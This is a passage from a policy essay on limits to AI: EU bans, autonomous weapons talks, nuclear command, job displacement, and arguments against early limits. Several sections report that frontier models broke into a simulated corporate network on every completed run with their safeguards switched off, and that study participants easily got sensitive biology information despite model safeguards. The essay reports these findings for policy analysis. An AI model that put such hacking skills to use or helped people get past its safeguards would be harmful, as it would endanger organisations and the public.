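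Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it before applying it to models from 2027. Hennis adds that the draft does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A more basic limitation is that keeping a model under authorised people's control does not protect everyone else from those people. A model that always accepts shutdown could still rate the warehouse worker's enthusiasm if her employer asked it to. The code's other rules might stop some abuses, but she would need a law like Article 5 for protection that neither her employer nor Microsoft can change.

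### Objections

Many critics think existing law already covers these harms, and there is good evidence for this. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank about €650,000 for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls, under rules that predate the AI Act. In 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under the same rules. After the Grok scandal, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

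But in all these cases the authorities acted after the harm had occurred. Data protection law also often requires weighing a company's interest against a person's privacy, so each company can argue that its own case is special. A ban settles the question in advance and applies to the seller as well as the user. Still, a ban will not do much better than fines against a foreign company that ignores European regulators. The Dutch authority complained that Clearview had not changed its conduct after earlier fines in other countries.

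A second complaint is that the terms are so vague that companies will abandon useful products. The manipulation ban, for example, depends on what counts as "significant harm". The Commission published its long guidelines two days after the first bans took effect, and Bundesnetzagentur notes that they are non-binding and each case must be assessed separately. A start-up with an app that nudges people to exercise might reasonably give up at the prospect of a €35 million fine, though the cap for a small company is lower. Economists have found measurable costs from Europe's data rules.

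The objection that the bans are vague is fair for those on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability, but weak for most of the others. A company knows whether it is scraping faces from the internet or reading its employees' emotions from their voices. Regulators could clarify the two vague bans by publishing more examples of lawful products or giving companies a binding answer before launch.

People also disagree about what dignity requires, even within Europe. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban all live face recognition in public, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. The compromise lets each country decide whether to allow those exceptions. Supporters of common limits reply that people who understand dignity differently, such as Kantians and Catholics, can still agree to reject social scoring. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, including China,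 adopted a non-binding recommendation that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, though several of those governments practise mass surveillance.

European policy is inconsistent on this point. EDRi objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal to use in the EU. Allowing these exports is hard to defend if the bans protect a dignity that everyone has, rather than merely reflecting European tastes. The EU could end the exports without first persuading any other country to agree.

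## Limits on AI weapons and military use

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not stop a government from buying a drone that selects people to kill, although it does stop one from scoring its citizens with AI. The laws of war cover such a drone, as they cover every weapon, but governments disagree about whether those laws are enough. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

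### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A drone that steers itself towards a target its pilot has picked does not meet this definition. Some weapons with a narrow task, such as the guns warships use against incoming missiles, have met it for decades, and few people want to ban those. The dispute is mostly about weapons that search a wide area for people or vehicles to attack.

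One argument for limits is that AI weapons could kill civilians without anyone being held accountable. Suppose a weapon mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle and kills them. As with the learning machines Matthias described, neither the programmer nor the operator chose that result. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody. Opponents of new law reply that commanders already answer for weapons they use recklessly. That is true when a commander could have foreseen the failure, but people often can't foresee how a neural network will behave in conditions it wasn't trained for.

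Automated weapons can also act too fast for people to correct their mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system had classified the planes as missiles. The human operators had very little time to check the classification. If both sides in a crisis had weapons that returned fire automatically, a similar mistake could start a battle before any commander knew about it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018) and compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped American share prices to plunge and recover within about half an hour. Nobody could halt two armies the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

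Autonomy also makes very large attacks cheaper. An army that flies 10,000 piloted drones at once needs thousands of pilots. If the drones chose their own targets, a handful of people could launch them all. At $1,000 each, the drones would cost $10 million, roughly the price of one modern tank. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that such drones would therefore be weapons of mass destruction, and they would be within reach of small states and militias.

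ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not deployed them widely. This limited deployment is the best reason to act soon, because stockpiles are hard to get rid of. Pope Leo XIV is among those who want rules before the weapons are too common to regulate easily. But a ban would be difficult to check, because a piloted drone can look identical to an autonomous one, and an army could make it autonomous with a software update.

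### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made a well-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it might follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. If he is right, a total ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

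Even with a lower error rate, autonomous weapons could make more mistakes in total, because cheap weapons encourage more attacks. Soldiers who hit the wrong target in 5% of 100 attacks make five mistakes, while a machine that hits the wrong target in 2% of 1,000 attacks makes 20. Drones running the same program also share its faults, so an enemy who learns to fool one can fool them all. And much of the gain in precision comes from better sensors and guidance, which an army can keep while a person still selects the target.

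### The Geneva negotiations

Many governments that want new law favour a two-tier treaty. One tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control or that nobody could use lawfully. The other would regulate the rest, for example by restricting what they may attack, how large an area they may search and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the two-tier approach in 2023 and asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

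Countries have not begun to negotiate a binding treaty on AI weapons. They discuss the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) called for a draft treaty in 2027. A committee chair then proposed concluding the talks by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

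The decisive conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, it still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same result. An expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will not decide until afterwards whether it should be binding.

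Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and contends that existing law already governs AI weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons that few armies would want. To fall under the ban, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to switch off once launched.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's assessment seems fairer, since any opponent can use its veto again in 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his target has been missed. Supporters could draft a treaty outside the convention without consensus, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

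Military planners doubt that rivals will abstain from autonomous weapons, and the war in Ukraine gives them a practical reason. Both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more likely to succeed. A treaty requiring a person to choose each target could still allow software to keep following a vehicle that a pilot selected before the link failed. But if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, a country that obeyed the treaty would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

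### People in nuclear launch decisions

Rivalry between states is a weaker objection when the limits apply to AI in nuclear command. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could not have launched anything, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

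Software might judge ambiguous alarms of nuclear attack better than a tired officer. But if it were right 99.99% of the time and faced one such alarm a week, it would still make a mistake about once every 190 years, which is too often when the mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could confirm even that accuracy in advance. Wiener pointed out in 1959 that a machine can't learn from real experience of nuclear war.

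Some American strategists have argued for an automated response to a nuclear attack because faster missiles could leave a president too little time to decide. But a country with submarines that can survive a first strike doesn't have to decide within minutes, so it gives up little by keeping people in charge, even if its rivals do not. The United States, Britain and France committed to doing so in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty. Under both, a leader with five minutes to decide could still approve whatever an AI system recommends, so a useful rule would also have to cover the software that filters the warnings.

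### AI-enabled cyberattack

For cyberattacks, testers can measure the dangerous capability directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its hardest test so far on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it planted none in this one.

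OpenAI's two newest models in the test broke in without human help on every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The April result, on a much easier network, comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

| Model | Simulated network | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
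|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Small, weakly defended, with a planted route | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and no security staff were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although they had no passwords, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So the test does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they did in this test, in which they had no internet access.

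*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. AISI tested different targets, and evaluators have no common standard for what counts as hardened, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating and still released it in November, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fuller access. The company had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it evidently judged that it had.

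Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer controls the model. Once an open-weight model has similar skills, anyone can remove its safeguards. Attackers already use weaker open-weight models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen an increase in AI-driven attacks since September. The agency attributed it largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, so ordinary security measures would have stopped many of them.

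The main objection to limiting AI's hacking skills is that defenders need the same skills. Someone has to find a flaw before it can be repaired, and AI is good at finding flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a copy of their research platform and found an error that would have let intruders impersonate other users. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

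But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that many organisations depend on old software and have few security staff. An attacker can also tolerate a tool that sometimes crashes its target, while a hospital cannot let an unreliable agent change its live systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC also thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.

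These arguments favour a delay over a permanent ban. If developers give a new model to maintainers of important software some months before everyone else, the maintainers can use it to find and fix many flaws before attackers have the model. The delay would do little for an organisation that takes a year to install updates.

### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are rarer than cyberattacks, but a single successful one could be far worse because a pathogen can spread. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But laboratory biology also takes manual skill, which people usually learn by practice and from colleagues.

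The best test of whether AI makes up for that lack of experience is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

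That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on its main measure. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend on smaller measures of progress. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

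AI made a much larger difference to work that people could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilled users could presumably have got more out of them. Most participants had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

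Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but little practical skill. Neither is strong evidence about the models of late 2026. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time its results came out the following February. Governments that wait for a clear result will therefore always be judging an earlier generation of models.

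A narrow limit would do relatively little harm, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Developers could refuse such help by default and give vetted researchers access. Companies that make DNA to order could also screen orders, which would help regardless of which AI model the customer had used. But vaccine research sometimes requires the same knowledge, so slow or unfair vetting would delay useful work.

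### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits on military use can also come from the companies that supply the models. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which left open the possibility that better ones would be. It objected to mass surveillance on principle. The Pentagon said it did not plan either use but wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It also said a contractor should not be able to veto military decisions.

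In late February 2026, Anthropic let a deadline to accept those terms pass. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The designation prevents defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said its terms also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

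Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the September ruling still stood.

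The Pentagon is right that voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally just buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did that and also restricted Anthropic's business with others. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, yet any developer needs some such ability to enforce limits on how customers use its models. A government that insists on models their makers cannot influence will have to set the limits itself. Congress could write the two limits Anthropic wanted into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

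## Limits to protect jobs and restrain inequality

Social limits, like ethical ones, would still have a purpose if researchers solved alignment. Better alignment might even speed up job losses, because companies hand more work to systems they trust.

Forecasts of job losses from AI differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares two predictions about AI's economic effects. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, an effect hardly anyone would notice.

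### How automation affects wages

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat a job as a collection of tasks. Automation replaces people in some of those tasks, which lowers demand for their work. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks machines still can't do. Finally, new technology creates new tasks. If AI drafts every translation, translators lose that work, but companies may have many more documents translated once the price falls, and someone has to check them.

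Wages depend on the balance of these effects. Workers' total pay equals their share of the economy's income multiplied by that income. Suppose workers receive 60% of a total income of 100, and automation cuts their share to 50%. If total income grows by 10%, their pay falls from 60 to 55. If it grows by 30%, their pay rises to 65, although their share is smaller. They break even at 20% growth. Automation therefore hurts workers most when it replaces them but adds little to total income, as when a self-checkout replaces a cashier but barely lowers the shop's costs.

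New tasks can raise workers' share again. In a Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the chatbot where their employer did not promote it, and about 17% where the employer did. The tasks included checking the chatbot's output and writing rules for using it. But new tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI can, and a general-purpose model might learn the jobs it creates, which earlier machines could not do.

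### Why speed matters

Even if wages eventually recover, workers' losses during the transition can justify slowing automation, as Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation*. In their model, a displaced worker's income drops, then partly recovers as she retrains and moves to another occupation. She can't borrow enough against her future wages, so money is worth far more to her this year than in ten years. The firm that automates her job ignores this because it values future profits at the market interest rate. It cuts her wages when she needs them most, in return for output that comes later. A government can improve on this by delaying some automation, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

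Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the US economy, using data on wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, half of the eventual automation took 16 years without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. That policy was a tax on automation that started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and faded to roughly zero by year 25, so it limited the pace of automation. Displaced workers gained the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lost 0.19% and later generations lost 0.08%.

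The overall gain was only 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had estimated it at 4%, so the estimate depends heavily on how economists set up the model.

Retraining is another bottleneck. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, compares two transitions that automate the same amount of work at different speeds. The number of people who complete retraining each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

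where U is the number waiting, ρ is the completion rate when there is no queue, and Z is the most that the system can handle. When few people are waiting, M is close to ρU. When the queue is long, M cannot rise above Z however many people join, so each waits longer and some give up looking for work.

In the slower transition, adoption took 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and 8% of displaced workers left the labour force for good. When adoption took only 4.4 years, 26% did. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker cost the others in the retraining queue a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. The faster transition was still better for overall welfare if AI eventually raised labour productivity by more than 7.2%. With the largest retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati considered, this threshold fell to 3.4%. A government could therefore train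 more instructors instead of slowing AI down, though that would also take time.

Competition can also make firms automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which displaced workers spend less, and each firm ignores most of the resulting loss because it falls on other firms. Suppose there are ten equal firms. Automating a job saves a firm $20,000, but the worker's reduced spending costs the ten firms $30,000 in total. The firm that automates bears only $3,000 of that loss, so it goes ahead. When all ten firms do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. The problem shrinks if displaced workers soon find other income, or if the people who receive the savings spend them.

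### Who receives the gains

When income shifts from wages to profits, it goes to the companies' owners. Beraja and Zorzi note that the wealthiest 10% of American households hold almost all domestically owned corporate shares. A displaced call-centre worker probably owns little or none of the company that replaced her, so its dividends can't make up for her lost wages.

Automation can also widen the income gap between workers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers and raises that of highly skilled ones. AI may not follow this pattern, since it does many tasks that people spend years at university learning.

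The problem is harder to fix between countries. When an American bank hires a call centre in Manila, most of the money pays Filipino wages, which the Philippine government taxes. If the bank buys an AI agent from a Californian company instead, Filipino workers lose those wages and the profits go to the United States. The United States could tax those profits to help its own displaced workers, but it has no obligation to help anyone in Manila. A country that loses jobs this way also loses the tax revenue it would need to compensate people.

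### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of job losses. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the records of ADP, an American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

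Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. As one would expect if AI were the cause, the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. In their regressions, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points once they accounted for how many people in each occupation had been to college. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduate jobs may have slumped for some other reason, or AI may affect them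 because it has learned what colleges teach. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, argues that higher interest rates are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which supports their argument.

A more direct test comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official data on pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was about zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%.

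Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it is not conclusive, because comparing adopters with non-adopters can't detect harm that falls on both. If a translation agency adopts AI and takes customers from one that doesn't, the second agency may stop hiring. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work on their own.

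Later studies have not settled the matter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in public American data. In official employer statistics, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. In a household survey, the fall was about 12%, but only 2% when they combined the same data differently. They also found declines of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI could have been a cause. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in those recessions too, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up.

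*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the new American graduates who entered the job market in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The result held when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This finding doesn't contradict the payroll records, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed. The evidence suggests that fewer young people are getting into jobs exposed to AI, and that AI is a plausible but unproven reason.

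### The American economy in late 2026

National figures show a growing economy with few signs of mass job displacement. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, a respectable gain but no sign of an AI boom. Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, show that about a quarter of businesses use AI.

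The same article reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Neither number measures AI's effect very well. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The construction jobs are temporary, and a laid-off accountant is unlikely to take one.

Labour's share of income has fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the share is below half for the full year, it will be the first such year since records began in 1929. The share fell because profits grew faster than pay, so total pay has not necessarily fallen.

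AI can't explain most of this decline. On another official measure, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and most of that fall came before ChatGPT. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate the AI boom, but he expects AI to concentrate gains among a few firms, at least at first. If he is right, AI will add to the existing trend, but it will be difficult to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

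### What the statistics may be missing

AI's abilities have changed much faster than the employment figures. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

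A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. Many jobs also involve talking to clients, working in a team or noticing mistakes in the instructions, and a customer who can't tell which projects will fail has to check them all. But the most reassuring study uses Danish records that ended ten months before the index existed, so it describes much weaker systems.

Companies may also be postponing layoffs. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect displacement on that scale and find that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports that the bank expects companies to keep hiring and firing very little for another year. A recession could then bring several years of displacement at once, and in Levy Yeyati's model,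 retraining can't keep up with displacement that sudden.

### When governments no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that job losses may also weaken people's control over their governments. States serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need staff and customers. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse an order. If AI does the work, people lose this leverage even though they keep their formal rights. The companies that own the AI would pay most of the taxes, so governments would have more reason to listen to them. Those companies could then use their influence to weaken the rules that still protect everyone else.

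As with dependence, people can lose control this way without any system disobeying them. Here they lose the power to demand a change as well as the practical ability to make one. Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps its staff loses business to companies that replace theirs with AI.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue and need fewer taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive citizens' loss of economic leverage. Politicians also court pensioners, who don't work but do vote. But there has never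 been a democracy in which almost no one's work was necessary. Oil states still need people to run hospitals and police the streets, and pensioners have working children who would object if a government abolished their pensions.

The argument gives a reason to protect employment that is unrelated to wages. It is speculative, and it would apply in full only after most people had lost their economic role. The American figures are far from that point.

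### Limits or compensation

Governments can restrict automation itself, or let it proceed and compensate the people it harms.

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Makes it more expensive to replace workers | Officials can't easily tell software that replaces people from software that helps them |
| Mandated human role | Reserves a task for a person | Customers keep paying for work a machine could do |
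| Slower deployment | Spreads job losses over more years | Delays the benefits as well |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Does nothing for someone who finds no job |
| Capital account | Gives each person a stake in companies' profits | Takes decades to build up |
| Basic income | Pays everyone, whether or not they work | Costs a great deal |

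Some of these limits already exist. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

Many economists prefer compensation because it preserves the gains from automation. Suppose that automating a job saves a firm $50,000 a year, and that the worker finds another job paying $20,000 less. A ban protects her $20,000 but forgoes the firm's $50,000. If the government instead taxes the firm $20,000 and gives it to her, she is no worse off and the firm still gains $30,000. A limit may also protect jobs only briefly if foreign competitors automate and take the firm's customers. Beraja and Zorzi accept that transfers would be the ideal policy if they fully made up for workers' inability to borrow, but recommend slowing automation because they doubt that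 any government will pay enough.

Some evidence suggests that wage insurance helps people who lose their jobs. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied an American programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Only those aged 50 or over could receive wage insurance, so the study compared workers on either side of that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the following years. But wage insurance works while there are other jobs to take. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, people would need an income that doesn't depend on a job.

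Paying each of about 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy. To pay the same amount, each person's capital account would need to hold $300,000 and earn 4% a year. A government that wants these accounts to replace wages in the 2040s would therefore have to start funding them now.

The main objection to compensation is that governments may never pay it. Economists also argued that the winners from free trade could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The American programme that was supposed to do this, Trade Adjustment Assistance, was always small, and in July 2022 Congress let it lapse for new applicants. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match the benefit of the automation tax. The total would be orders of magnitude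 larger than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the objection more serious, because people who live on a basic income depend on the government that pays it and can't strike if the payments stop.

Amodei would combine the two approaches. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If job losses are large and permanent, he would add capital accounts or a basic income, which he suggests funding by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. He accepts that such policies would make markets less efficient, but expects growth from AI to make up for the loss. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. He also argues that people's need for purpose ultimately matters more than their need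 for money, and that policy can only provide more time to meet it. This supports slowing job losses even where compensation is generous.

Limits are also politically vulnerable, because a legislature that won't fund wage insurance may not pass an automation tax either, and a later legislature could repeal the tax. Governments could make promises of compensation harder to break by passing it in advance, with payments that start automatically when, for example, employment falls below a set level. Such a law would cost little if the job losses never came, and workers would be voting on it while employers still needed them. An automation tax could help fund the payments, although it would raise less if it discouraged automation.

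## The case against early limits

Opponents of early limits on AI development think the limits would give up some of the technology's gains, including millions of lives saved. Many economists object to limits on automation for a similar reason, and prefer to compensate the people who lose from it. Some opponents of AI limits also think that governments would write them badly, that stronger defences would work better, or that limits would concentrate power in a few companies and states. Others worry that a pause would make the next advance more dangerous.

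### Delay costs lives

The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in an October 2023 manifesto, writing that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he wrote, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. He called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". A commentator in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few of the proposed limits would affect narrow medical software, but a cap on frontier models would delay any cure those models helped to find.

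The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the argument in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom's conclusion surprised many of his readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI.

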